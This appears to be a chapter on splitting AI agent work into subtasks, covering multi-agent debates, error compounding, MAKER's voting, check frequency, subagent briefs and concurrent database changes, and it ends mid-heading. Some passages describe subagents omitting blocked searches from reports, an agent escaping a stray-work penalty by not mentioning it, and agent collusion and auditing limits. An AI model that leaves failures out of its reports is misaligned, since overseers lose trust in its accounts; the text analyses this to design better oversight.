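In June 2025, two companies that build agents published apparently opposite advice a day apart. Cognition co-founder Walden Yan, whose company makes the coding agent Devin, argued for using a single agent by default. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a research system in which a lead agent directs several subagents.

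Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, gives the example of building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One subagent, assigned the background, builds something that looks like Super Mario, and another builds a bird that doesn't move as it should. Giving both subagents the full original request might prevent these misunderstandings, but the bird and background could still clash because each subagent makes style choices the other can't see. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a session with Yan that September, compares splitting a task to a game of telephone.

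Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal test of research tasks. When asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the multi-agent system divided up the search and succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly and failed. But Anthropic's multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents use about four times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore come from using nearly four times as many tokens, and the comparison doesn't show how much splitting the task helped.

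The two companies disagreed less than it seemed. Anthropic wrote that most coding has fewer parts that agents can do in parallel, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. Yan accepted subagents that only answer questions, such as those that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, used at the time. A subagent that only reads does something close to answering questions, whereas two subagents that write can change the environment based on conflicting assumptions that neither reports.

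The difference between reading and writing explains most of the dispute, but it isn't enough to decide whether to split a task. Web research is reading, yet Kim and colleagues found that, on an equal budget, splitting it improved results by 9% at best and worsened them by 35% with independent agents. Answering questions that link several facts is also reading, and single agents did at least as well as multiple agents because finding one fact often depends on knowing another.

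Some coding tasks can be split among many agents. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) mentions large demonstrations in which many agents built a web browser and a C compiler, the latter an Anthropic project of about 100,000 lines. Yan notes that these projects had a simple success criterion that agents could check, which most real software lacks. Many agents can work on a compiler because tests can show whether each change helped.

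Yan has also changed his position and now recommends groups in which several agents contribute ideas but only one writes. He still considers unstructured swarms of agents mostly a distraction. Devin can also manage other Devins by giving them parts of a large job, although Yan says these managers tend to assume their subagents have information that the subagents lack. Anthropic has released a test feature that lets its smaller models consult larger ones, which also keeps a single agent in charge of the work.

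The best way to split a task for doing the work may not be the best for judging it. Yan reports that Cognition's code reviewer works best when it starts without the coding agent's context, because it then has to question choices that the coding agent took for granted. His 2025 advice had been to share as much context as possible between agents. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, and Yan classes about 58% of them as severe. These are the company's own figures, without a count of false alarms. The coding agent also has to filter the reviewer's findings, since it knows what the user asked for.

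### Questions to ask before splitting

Someone deciding whether to split a task should first settle whether the aim is better performance or easier oversight. Three further questions then apply:

- How tightly do the parts depend on each other? Parts belong together if a choice in one can force changes in another.
- Does each part have its own check, which gives a meaningful result before the other parts are finished?
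- What does coordination cost? The bill includes writing instructions, passing messages, reading the same material twice and checking the combined result.

In the migration task, copying the records is a good step to split. Once an agent has settled the conversion rules, an orchestrator can divide the 40,000 customers into eight batches of 5,000. The batches don't depend on each other as long as any customer with two accounts has both in the same batch. A program can check each batch by counting the records and comparing their fields with the originals under the conversion rules. Coordinating the agents takes little work because they all use the same rules and each returns a short report.

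One agent should handle both the schema (the layout of the new database's tables and columns) and the billing code, because two agents would have to tell each other about every change. The format of the renewal dates affects when the code charges customers, and work on the code reveals facts about the data, such as the two meanings of "status", that may require changes to the schema. A program can confirm that the schema is valid, but only the billing code can show whether it contains everything billing needs.

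The overseer can still judge that agent's work in stages. If the agent pauses after drafting the schema, the overseer can catch obvious problems before the agent writes code that depends on it. The overseer can approve the schema only provisionally at that point, because the comparison of old and new invoices tests the schema and the code together.

If a single script could copy all 40,000 records in a few minutes, using eight agents would save no useful time. Batches would still help the overseer, who could check the first one before the script runs on the rest.

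## Choosing the size of a subtask

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 13% chance of getting all 200 steps of the migration task right (0.99^200 = 0.134). If an overseer stops the agent partway and checks its work, they can catch an error before later steps build on it. The overseer has to decide how often to stop the agent, which determines how many steps go into each subtask.

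### How errors compound

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same arithmetic to work out how long a task a model can finish. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before, and the model never corrects a mistake. The longest task it completes with success rate t then has about

H = ln(t) / ln(p)

steps. At 99% accuracy per step, a model completes a 69-step task about half the time. At 99.9%, it can do the same with a 693-step task. A gain of less than one percentage point per step makes the task ten times longer, which is why Sinha and colleagues think that tests made of short tasks understate progress.

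They then tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, almost never got the first turn wrong, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake.

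Part of the decline came from the models' own earlier errors. When wrong totals were inserted into the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes later, including the larger models. Qwen3 models that reason before answering stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Models without this reasoning did better when they saw only the most recent turns. That fix worked because the running total contained everything they needed, whereas an agent's last few steps rarely contain everything it needs.

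The 13% for the migration task is therefore a rough estimate. It would be too high if the agent gets worse as it goes along. It also excludes runs in which the agent makes a mistake and then repairs it, which agents can often do.

Sinha and colleagues also varied the size of the turns while keeping the total number of additions fixed. Qwen3-32B did worse with many small turns. Gemma3-12B did best with very small or very large turns and badly with sizes in between. No size was best for both models, so a size that suits one model may not suit its successor.

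### One step per call

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo et al., 2025) uses the smallest possible subtasks. Its system, MAKER, solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

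MAKER makes each move as follows:

1. A program gives a language model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with one move and the position that results.
2. The program throws the reply away if it is too long or in the wrong format, and asks again.
3. It keeps collecting valid replies until one answer has k more votes than any other. Meyerson and colleagues call this first-to-ahead-by-k voting.
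4. It passes the winning move and position to a fresh call, which sees nothing else of what came before.

To calculate how often this works, they assume that all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k. If every vote switches sides, the wrong answer wins by k instead, and the new sequence is less likely by a factor of ((1−p)/p)^k. The right answer therefore wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k). A task of s steps, with m steps in each call, succeeds only if the right answer wins all s/m votes:

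p_full = (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)^(−s/m)

MAKER uses m = 1. For the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives these results:

| Accuracy of one step | Lead required (k) | Chance of no errors in 1,048,575 steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 (no voting) | practically 0% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 35% | 2 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 99.9% | 3 |
| 90% | 7 | 80% | 9 |
| 90% | 8 | 98% | 10 |

A model that is right only 90% of the time therefore needs k = 8 for at least a 90% chance of finishing, and it uses more than three times as many calls as a model that is right 99.9% of the time.

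The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99.9% accuracy, raising k by one lets the task be about a thousand times longer for the same chance of success. The total cost is approximately

c · s · k / (p^(m−1) · (2p − 1))

where c is the cost of generating one step. This grows a little faster than s when m = 1, but exponentially in m. At 99% accuracy, and leaving aside small changes in k, putting 200 steps in each call costs about seven times as much as putting in one. Putting in 1,000 costs about 23,000 times as much.

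The cost rises sharply because two replies count as votes for the same answer only if they match on every step, and long replies rarely do. This is a strong argument for tiny steps if voting is the only way to find errors, but a weaker one if the result can be tested. Two agents may write different scripts that both copy the customer records correctly. A test can accept either script, but voting would count them as different answers. Longer blocks still fail more often, so the agent would need more attempts, but the attempts wouldn't have to match.

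### The 20-disk run

Meyerson and colleagues measured how often various models got a random sample of moves wrong, then used the cost formula to estimate the price of a full run with each. The open-source model gpt-oss-20B had the lowest estimated cost, but they found OpenAI's service more reliable and chose gpt-4.1-mini, the cheapest proprietary model. It is small and does not reason at length before answering. Among the proprietary models, o3-mini made the fewest errors but would have cost far more in total. In two separate runs on 10,000 sampled moves, gpt-4.1-mini did not get any move wrong in both. They aimed for a 95% chance of success, which required k = 3.

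The full run completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The first three votes decided the vast majority of the moves. Only a few needed more than five rounds of voting, and one, step 10,241, needed 18.

Suspicious replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them mattered because they tended to recur on the same moves. Replies of up to about 700 tokens were wrong roughly once in a thousand times, while longer ones were wrong around 10% of the time. In one reply, the model misread which disks it could move, repeatedly questioned whether the instructions made sense, and ran out of space. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million moves. The actual number was much higher when the program tried to repair badly formatted replies, and fell when it discarded them.

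### What the result depends on

Every prompt included a strategy: if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code could follow this rule. They wanted to test whether a model can carry out a plan over a very long sequence of moves, separately from whether it can come up with one.

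The prompt also contained the whole state of the puzzle, so choosing the next move required no knowledge of earlier ones. In the migration task, however, the two meanings of "status" affect the billing code long after the agent discovers them, so fresh calls that see only the current file would get some steps wrong however many of them voted.

Each move had exactly one right answer, which made votes easy to count. The researchers could compute that answer for any position, so they could measure the error rate before the run. Asking the model three times had no side effects, because no move was made until the vote was over. An agent can also vote on a command before running it, but it cannot run the command three times on a live database and then choose the best result.

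The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every step. Step 10,241 shows how this assumption can fail. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, so the list for peg 2 began with 14, 11, 10 and continued down to 2. In the two wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. One reply then wrote disk 13 at the start of the list and the other wrote it at the end, so the program counted them as different answers. If the program had compared only the moves, it would have counted both replies as votes for the same wrong move.

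The outcome of a vote can depend on how the wrong votes are spread. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) gives an example in which each of 16 calls is right with probability 0.3, wrong with probability 0.6 and otherwise gives no answer. The right answer gets the most votes 7.4% of the time if there is only one wrong answer, but 88.7% of the time if the wrong votes are spread evenly over 32 answers. MAKER's worst-case assumption already puts all the wrong votes on one answer, but MAKER still needs the right answer to be more common than that one at every step.

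*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models shared errors as a hidden condition that changes the error rate of all nine voters at once. If the condition makes each voter wrong more than half the time, extra votes make a wrong verdict more likely. If one step in a million had such a condition, a 20-disk run would have about a 65% chance of including at least one, and raising k would not help.

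Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models. The second option may help less than hoped. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites research in which different models often gave the same wrong answer.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They took the division into steps as given, and say that nobody knows which important problems have no suitable division, or have one that is too expensive to find. A more general system would need to handle different kinds of steps, recognize answers that mean the same thing but don't match exactly, and work without knowing the number of steps in advance. Not knowing the number of steps seems the least serious problem, because k depends on it so weakly that a rough guess would do.

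### Whether tiny steps are safer

Meyerson and colleagues also argue that systems like MAKER would be safer. A model that sees only one small step has little opportunity to do anything else, and people can isolate and audit each step. Agents that work separately would find it harder to collude. Small models may be enough for most of the work, which would avoid the risks of more capable ones.

They did not test these claims, and some are better supported than others. Narrow permissions limit the damage a single call can do, regardless of the details of the puzzle. Separating the calls also makes deliberate coordination harder, but it doesn't help with faults that copies of a model share, such as the misreading at step 10,241.

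Auditing is the weakest part of the argument. A million correct steps can carry out a bad plan, and in MAKER the plan came from the researchers. If a model had written it, the overseer would mainly need to judge the strategy, which can't be done by checking individual moves. In the migration task, deleting the old database takes one short, clear command, but a model that sees only that step cannot know that a tenth of the records never reached the new one.

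### Less regular tasks

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the 20-disk run. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats MAKER as an example of the kind of cross-checking it analyses, but describes the two as similar in structure, not in mechanism.

Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt at an extension in a smaller experiment on multiplying large numbers, where the model also had to choose the steps. One set of calls proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the answers, and another set voted on the proposals. The system then split the parts again, up to a fixed depth. As the number of votes rose, it reached a perfect score on pairs of five-digit numbers and about 95% on pairs of six-digit numbers, both well above a single call. This relaxes one condition, since nobody supplied the steps, but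 multiplication still has a single right answer and no hidden state.

The pilot study *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) is closer to office work. Agents worked out the value-added tax on invented cross-border sales. Each case needed five decisions: the type of goods, which country's rules apply, the rate, any exemption, and whether the customer has to account for the tax instead of the seller. Santos changed only how many workers shared the decisions and kept the model, tools and automatic checks the same.

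| Workers | Correct cases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 5 | 77% |

With one worker, the first mistake was usually about which country's rules applied, while with five it was usually in the final decision, which depends on all the others. The middle sizes reduced both problems. But there were only 40 cases, run five times each, and the lead over five workers fell short of the margin Santos had set in advance. An agent without an orchestrator, given the same number of tokens as the two-worker version, scored 6.5 points lower, a difference that could also be due to chance.

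Santos then inserted a single false record in the correct format. Every arrangement got worse, but those with the most workers declined most, which reversed the ranking. This is probably because a worker with a narrow subtask sees too little of the case to question what it receives. The automatic checks tested whether a record was complete, cited a rule and agreed with that rule, so a plausible false record could pass. Smaller subtasks gave the system more places to check, but did not make the checks better at catching this kind of error.

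Designers of agent systems also tend to choose medium-sized subtasks. *Skill-MAS* (2026), a system that assembles groups of agents, has its planner use three to six subtasks for most jobs, on the grounds that too many would dilute information. This range is a rule of thumb, not a measurement. The number may also change as the system works. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), plans for one set of web tasks grew from an average of 2.1 subtasks to 4.3 as the system added retries.

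### The migration task with an imperfect check

Voting is a poor fit for most of the migration task, but an overseer can check the work at the end of each block of steps. Suppose that:

- the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent;
- the check catches 90% of faulty blocks and never rejects a good one;
- after a rejection, the agent goes back to a clean state and redoes the block until it passes. This is possible only while its actions can be undone.

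Let m be the number of steps in a block and a = 0.99^m the chance that the agent gets the whole block right. Let d be the share of faulty blocks that the check catches. On each attempt, the block is right and passes with probability a, or is faulty and passes anyway with probability (1 − a)(1 − d). A block that has passed is therefore right with probability

a / (a + (1 − a)(1 − d))

The whole task succeeds if all 200/m accepted blocks are right. With 20 steps per block, a is 0.818, and 1.8% of attempts produce a faulty block that passes the check. A block that passes is right 97.8% of the time, and all ten are right 80% of the time.

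| Steps per block | Success if the check catches 90% | Success if it catches 99% | Steps run with the 90% check | Checks run with the 90% check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 61% | 94% | 907 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 80% | 98% | 239 | 12 |
| 5 | 81% | 98% | 209 | 42 |
| 1 | 82% | 98% | 202 | 202 |

Even a single check at the end raises the success rate from 13% to 61%, but the agent has to do the whole job four or five times on average. Going from one block to ten is a clear improvement and saves a lot of work. Going from ten blocks to forty adds about one percentage point and more than triples the number of checks.

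Making blocks smaller eventually stops helping because each block contains fewer faults but there are more blocks. With short blocks, about m in every hundred contain a fault, and the check misses a tenth of those. Across 200/m blocks, that is about 0.2 missed faults for the whole task, whatever m is. The chance of missing no faults is about 82%, and splitting further cannot raise it.

Smaller subtasks help mainly when they are easier to check, because a better check can raise the success rate. If checking five steps is easier than checking twenty, and the check catches 99% of faulty subtasks instead of 90%, success rises from 81% to 98%.

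Smaller subtasks can also be harder to check. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) models how often to check a chain of reasoning, and assumes that more frequent checks are at least as accurate. That assumption may be reasonable for a mathematical proof, where a reader can follow each line, but it is less safe for an agent's work. If five-step blocks leave out so much context that the check catches only 80% of faults, the success rate falls to 66%, compared with a success rate of 80% for twenty-step blocks.

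Blocks should end where a good check becomes available, even if this makes them unequal in length. In the migration task, a program can check a finished batch of copied records, but five steps into writing the conversion script there may be nothing to run, so the overseer can only read unfinished code. Similarly, the billing code's tests may fail halfway through a change simply because the agent has not finished.

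Checks also cost something. *Sherlock* (2025), a system for running agent workflows, was designed partly because checking with extra model calls can be so expensive, with increases of up to 53.2 times on coding benchmarks. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, worked out how to balance the cost of checking against the cost of redoing work. They assume a check that never makes a mistake and costs as much as c steps. The cheapest block size is then

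m* = ½ (√(c² + 4c/β) − c), where β = −ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, the best interval between checks is nine or ten steps if a check takes as much work as one step, about 20 if it takes as much as five, and about 36 if it takes as much as twenty.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on chains of 16 arithmetic steps with very large numbers, using GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026. The model got about 4.9% of steps wrong. Without checks, it completed 51 of 100 chains correctly. Their rule for choosing the interval, which they had fixed in advance, selected a check every four steps. With those checks, one of 100 new chains failed, and the cost matched the forecast. But a program could compute the exact answer for each block, which is a better check than most agent tasks allow.

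They also gave the model chains of 16 linked maths problems. When it answered a whole chain in one call, it got 65 of 70 final answers right. When it worked one problem at a time and a second call checked each answer, it got all 70 right but used about two and a half times as many input tokens. Splitting helped only a little because the model could already solve most of these chains in one call. As models improve, the blocks that need a separate check should get longer.

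In the arithmetic test, error rates varied sharply between steps, so a single average described them poorly. The same is probably true of the migration task. An agent is more likely to go wrong while working out the conversion rules than when running the finished script on the eighth batch. The overseer should check the rules after a few steps, using a handful of customers whose data is hard to convert, and can let the later batches run much longer between checks.

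## Giving each subtask the context it needs

By step 120 of the migration task, the agent's context holds pages of table listings, failed scripts and error messages, but only a few lines matter for the billing code. An orchestrator that gives the billing code to a new subagent has to choose which lines to pass on and in what form.

### Why long contexts cause errors

Models make more mistakes as their context fills up, long before they reach its limit. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tested GPT-5, which has a limit of 272,000 tokens. GPT-5 scored 44 out of 100 on questions that depended on almost every line of a 131,000-token text, and 0.1 on questions about pairs of entries in a text of only 32,000 tokens. It did much better at finding a single phrase in a long text. The length of context a model can handle therefore depends on how much of that context the task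 needs.

Agents have the same problem. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) kept an agent's task the same but enlarged the environment, so that the agent had to read more to do it. Success rates generally fell, although better ways of managing the context recovered much of the loss.

Subagents spread the reading across several contexts. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) cites research that traces the decline in performance on long inputs to a limit on how much information a model can combine across them. If that is the cause, the goal is to keep down the peak context, the most that any one agent has to read at once, even if the total across all agents goes up.

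Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, disagrees and blames the number of steps. Nine models had to track things like account balances through up to 32 operations. Their success fell faster with a shortened history than with the full one. But the shortened history left out some of the models' own earlier work, so the result may only show that losing information does more harm than a long context. The tasks were also artificial, and most of the models were small or old. The experiment is still a good warning against simply cutting off the oldest part of an agent's history.

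### Handing over everything, or a summary

The simplest way to hand over a subtask is to copy the orchestrator's whole trajectory to the subagent. This leaves nothing out, but the subagent starts with a context as long as the orchestrator's. That context also includes conclusions the orchestrator has since corrected. If the orchestrator assumed at step 40 that both databases store dates the same way, and found out at step 90 that they don't, the trajectory contains both statements. *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu, 2026) found that inheriting the full context harmed some smaller models. A subagent can act on an outdated conclusion even when its context contains the right answer.

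A summary is much shorter, but it leaves out whatever its writer did not expect to matter. Many agents summarise their history when their context is nearly full. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, an agent that did this scored 70.5 on web research, where GPT-5 alone could not fit the documents into its context. On the questions about pairs of entries it scored 0.1, no better than GPT-5 alone, because answering them required details that a summary drops. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the summaries, so a better summariser might have lost less detail.

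Automatic summaries can also come at a bad moment, such as halfway through fixing a bug. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, let the agent choose when to condense its context. The agent opens a branch for a subtask, does the work there, and closes the branch with a short message. The surrounding program then removes the branch's steps from the context and keeps the message. A branch begins with everything in the main thread, so the orchestrator doesn't have to guess what the subtask will need, and information is lost only when the branch closes.

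One experiment compared a folding agent that could read 32,000 tokens at a time and open up to ten branches with the same model working in a single context of 327,000 tokens.

| Agent | Web research | Software faults |
|---|---|---|
| One long context, no extra training | 48% | 55% |
| Summarising, no extra training | 39% | 49% |
| Folding, no extra training | 42% | 49% |
| One long context, standard training | 54% | 57% |
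| Summarising, standard training | 53% | 55% |
| Folding, standard training | 57% | 56% |
| Folding, with extra rewards for good branching | 62% | 58% |

With the same training, folding did about as well as the long context while reading a tenth as much at a time. Its clearer lead on web research came from extra rewards that penalised the agent for doing bulky work in the main thread or for straying from the subtask while in a branch.

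### Records with fixed fields

An orchestrator can also fill in a structured task record, with fields such as the goal, inputs and expected output. The record leaves out anything that has no field, but an empty field is easy to notice. Most systems use free text instead. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal assistant built from agents, notes that free text is flexible but makes the result depend on how well the orchestrator words the task.

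*AppSci-Bench* (2026) measured how often telling an orchestrator to "include relevant context" fails. The orchestrator delegated software builds to a coding subagent that saw only the text in each call and any files already in the workspace. In 29 of 292 builds, the program failed because of a field name that the orchestrator knew but never passed on. The true figure is probably higher, because the count excludes details that the orchestrator passed on only after the subagent had written the code. On compliance tasks, where most of these failures occurred, the affected builds scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest.

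A comparison by Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggests that fixed fields help. They studied skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of job. An agent normally loads a skill's instructions into its own context and follows them. In the alternative the researchers tested, a subagent gets the instructions in a fresh context, plus any input the main agent supplies, and returns only its final message.

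They ran both versions on 64 long tasks from a benchmark called SkillsBench, with two sets of skills, one written by people and one by models. Few of the human-written skills stated what input they needed or what they would produce, while all of the model-written skills stated both. For example, the description of a model-written skill that turns a security scan into a table lists as inputs the location of the scan report, the severity levels to include and the columns, and then lists the fields in the output.

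With the first set, loading skills into one context worked at least as well as subagents for every model. With the second set, subagents did better, and small models gained the most. The subagents' lead also grew when the researchers filled the main context with descriptions of irrelevant tools. For the two strongest models, subagents lowered the peak context on more than 80% of tasks, but they used considerably more tokens in total because the main agent had to repeat information it already had.

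The models wrote the second set from successful attempts at the same 64 tasks, so they already had evidence of what each subtask would need. This doesn't favour subagents over loaded skills, since both used the same folders. But an orchestrator facing an unfamiliar database doesn't have that advantage, because it has to write the input list before anyone has done the job.

### Files the subagent can look up

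The orchestrator can avoid some of this guessing by leaving material in files for the subagent to search. When Zhang and colleagues gave the coding tool Claude Code text in a file instead of in the prompt, its score on questions about code rose from 12 to 62. Its score on research across 1,000 documents, which were too long for the prompt, rose from 0 to 84.

Their own design, the recursive language model, goes further. The program stores the input as a variable, and the model at first sees little more than its length and opening words. The model writes code to inspect parts of the input, and the code can call further copies of a model on those parts, thousands of times if necessary. The results stay in variables too, so they don't fill up the main context. These are the scores with GPT-5 as the main model:

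| Method | Questions about code | Research in 1,000 documents | Questions that need every line | Questions that need pairs of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24 | 0 | 44 | 0.1 |
| Summarising agent | 58 | 71 | 46 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode (a coding agent) with the text in a file | 64 | 94 | 52 | 5 |
| Recursive model, no calls to copies | 58 | 88 | 36 | 44 |
| Recursive model, one level of calls | 62 | 91 | 56 | 58 |

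An ordinary coding agent given the text in a file did slightly better on the first two kinds of question, so most of the benefit there comes from keeping the text out of the context. Calling copies of the model helped when the answer depended on the whole text. The method could help an agent search the old database for oddities, but all four kinds of question only involve reading, so the results are little evidence of how well it would work for delegating tasks that change things.

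Files leave nothing out, but a subagent, like a newcomer to Ought's relay, has no reason to search them for a fact it doesn't know it needs. Another agent may also have changed a file since the orchestrator wrote the brief.

*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines files with short summaries. It splits everyday requests, such as revising a slide deck from online sources, into at most six subtasks and does them in order. Each subtask gets the original request for reference, its own description, and the answers and files from earlier subtasks, but not their trajectories.

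On 104 tasks, the system scored 0.771 without splitting or a final check, 0.804 with either one alone, and 0.821 with both. Average time per task rose from 28 minutes to 54. The experiment doesn't show how much the handover contributed, because every version kept the features that manage context. When Zheng and colleagues turned those features off, the agent ran out of context or lost track of earlier work. The results show that an agent can finish many tasks of this kind without the full history, although the version with neither splitting nor checking beat the complete system on 12 tasks.

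### What the orchestrator no longer sees

Information is also lost when subagents report back. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked four models for sets of independent facts, such as the publication years of five books. In one setup, a single agent searched the web itself. In the other, an orchestrator had to send each question to a subagent running the same model, and saw only the final answers. On facts from before the models' training ended, both setups got 77% right. On newer facts, the single agent got 75% and the orchestrator 66%, even though the subagents could make up to twice as many searches in total.

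Some of these errors began in the brief. One orchestrator assumed that a new novel, *The Calamity Club*, was a film, and told its subagent to find the film's release year. Other errors came from what subagents left out of their reports. A website blocked one subagent, which didn't mention this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked too. Orchestrators also rejected correct answers because they couldn't see the supporting evidence. Telling subagents to report failed searches helped only a little. The tasks were short, so fresh contexts offered little benefit, and the results mostly reflect the drawbacks of delegating.

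In *LCM* (2026), a system for managing agents' context, a subagent's tool calls stay private and its parent receives only the final answer. The missing steps matter for oversight even when the answer is right. If subagents can delegate too, there are more layers between the orchestrator and the work. When a subagent delegates, LCM requires it to state which work it is handing over and which it is keeping, mainly to stop it from passing on the whole job.

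The steps the orchestrator doesn't see are usually still on record. The program that runs the subagents can save every trajectory, as Piriyakulkij and colleagues did by logging every model request and response. A person or a separate overseer model can then read the full record. This helps less in iterated amplification, where the overseer is also the orchestrator. But an orchestrator that can open the logs when something looks wrong recovers some of the benefit without filling its context.

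However, designers don't always give the checker the logs. Judging by the prompt that Zheng and colleagues print, the final check in OneDayAgent covers the request, the agent's summary and the files it produced. If a subtask had deleted an unrelated file along the way, nothing in these would show it. In the folding experiment, a model decided whether a branch had strayed from its subtask by reading only the branch's instructions and closing message, so an agent that strayed could avoid the penalty by not mentioning it.

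A return message should therefore cover more than the answer. In *RobotUse* (2026), a main agent gives goals to a subagent that controls a robot. The subagent returns the outcome and the reason for it, a current image of the scene, the choices and corrections it made, and any unresolved problems. For software, a list of everything the subagent changed can replace the image. Because the message is still the subagent's own account of its work, it should also include the locations of the test output and the full trajectory.

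### A brief for the billing code

Suppose one agent has settled the new database's layout and the conversion rules, and the orchestrator gives the billing code to a fresh subagent. The brief could be this short:

1. Change the code in the `billing` folder so that it reads from the new database. What customers pay, and when, must stay the same.
2. The layout of the new database is in `schema.sql`.
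3. The new database stores renewal times in universal time. The old one used each customer's local time. Convert back to local time before choosing the day to charge.
4. In the old database, "status" shows whether a subscription is active. In the new one, it shows whether the customer can log in. Use "plan_state" to decide whom to charge.
5. Some customers have two accounts. Bill each account separately.
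6. Edit only the `billing` folder. Do not write to either database, charge anyone or send email.
7. Run last month's invoices through the old code and the new code, and compare each customer's total.
8. Report the files you changed, the test results, any failures, any assumptions you made and anything unfinished. Say where the full log is.

Line 3 is the dangerous one to leave out. For example, a customer in Tokyo has a subscription that renews at midnight on 10 March. Tokyo is nine hours ahead of universal time, so the new database stores the renewal as 3 p.m. on 9 March. Code that uses the stored date without converting it to Tokyo time charges the customer a day early. The customer still pays once in March, so the totals match, the test on line 7 passes, and the subagent reports success without saying anything false.

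Leaving out line 4 would probably do less damage. The new code would charge people who have cancelled but can still log in, so their totals would differ and the test would fail. The orchestrator should take the most care to include facts whose omission the test would not catch, or improve the test. If line 7 also compared charge dates, the subagent would find the Tokyo error even with line 3 missing.

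## Subtasks that change the same environment

In the migration task, one subagent may still be tidying the new database while another rewrites the billing code. Suppose the first renames a column from `renewal` to `renews_at`. Meanwhile, the billing subagent writes a query that uses `renewal` to find the customers to charge, and tests it on an hour-old copy of the database. The rename is correct and the query passes its test, but the query will fail on the current database because it uses the old column name.

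If the rename finishes first, the billing subagent sees the new name and writes a working query. If the query is written first, the rename breaks it, unless the renaming subagent also searches the code for the old name. If they work at the same time, neither sees the other's change. A query that uses the old name at least stops with an error, so the mistake is visible. If the first subagent had kept a price column's name but changed its unit from euros to cents, the query would run and charge customers a hundred times too much.

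### When two subtasks are independent

Questions avoid this problem because they leave the environment e unchanged, so their order matters only if one needs the other's answer. A subtask A that acts turns e into a new environment, A(e). The overseer may find that A(e) and B(e) are both right, but the company ends up with B(A(e)) or A(B(e)). If the subtasks overlap in time, the result may be one that neither order would have produced.

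Two subtasks are independent if neither changes anything that the other reads or writes. With R for what a subtask reads and W for what it writes, this means

W(A) ∩ (R(B) ∪ W(B)) = ∅ and W(B) ∩ (R(A) ∪ W(A)) = ∅

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to single tool calls. Independent subtasks can run in any order, or at once, with the same result. The test is stricter than necessary. For example, if one agent adds a line to a log that another agent has read, their subtasks are not independent, but this usually causes no harm.

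Even when each agent writes only to its own files, an agent can go wrong by reading something that another agent is about to change. Lyu and colleagues recorded an example on a live cluster, a group of machines that run a company's services. A faulty update had left several services running a bad version of their software. Agent A had to find and repair them all, while Agent B had to prepare a test copy of one service, matching whatever version that service was running.

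1. A listed the services and found three to repair.
2. B read the version of its service, which was still the bad one.
3. B created the test copy with the bad version.
4. A repaired the three services on its list.

Both agents reported success, but the test copy was left with the bad version and was due to receive customers at the next release. Running the agents one after the other would have prevented this, because either B would have copied the repaired version or A would have found four services to repair. The agents never wrote to the same object, but B's work made a list incomplete while A was relying on it to be complete.

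Database researchers call a result serializable if running the jobs one at a time, in some order, would have produced it. Serializability is a sensible minimum requirement for subtasks that run at the same time, but it doesn't guarantee that every order is acceptable.

A check also reads the environment, so its result applies only to the state in which it ran. For example, a check that compares old and new invoices depends on the billing code, the database layout and last month's data. If the overseer approves the billing code at step 140 and a subagent renames a column at step 150, the approval is no longer valid, even though the billing code hasn't changed. An overseer can guard against this by recording which versions of which files and tables each check used, and repeating the check if any of them change.

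### Two agents with separate copies of the code

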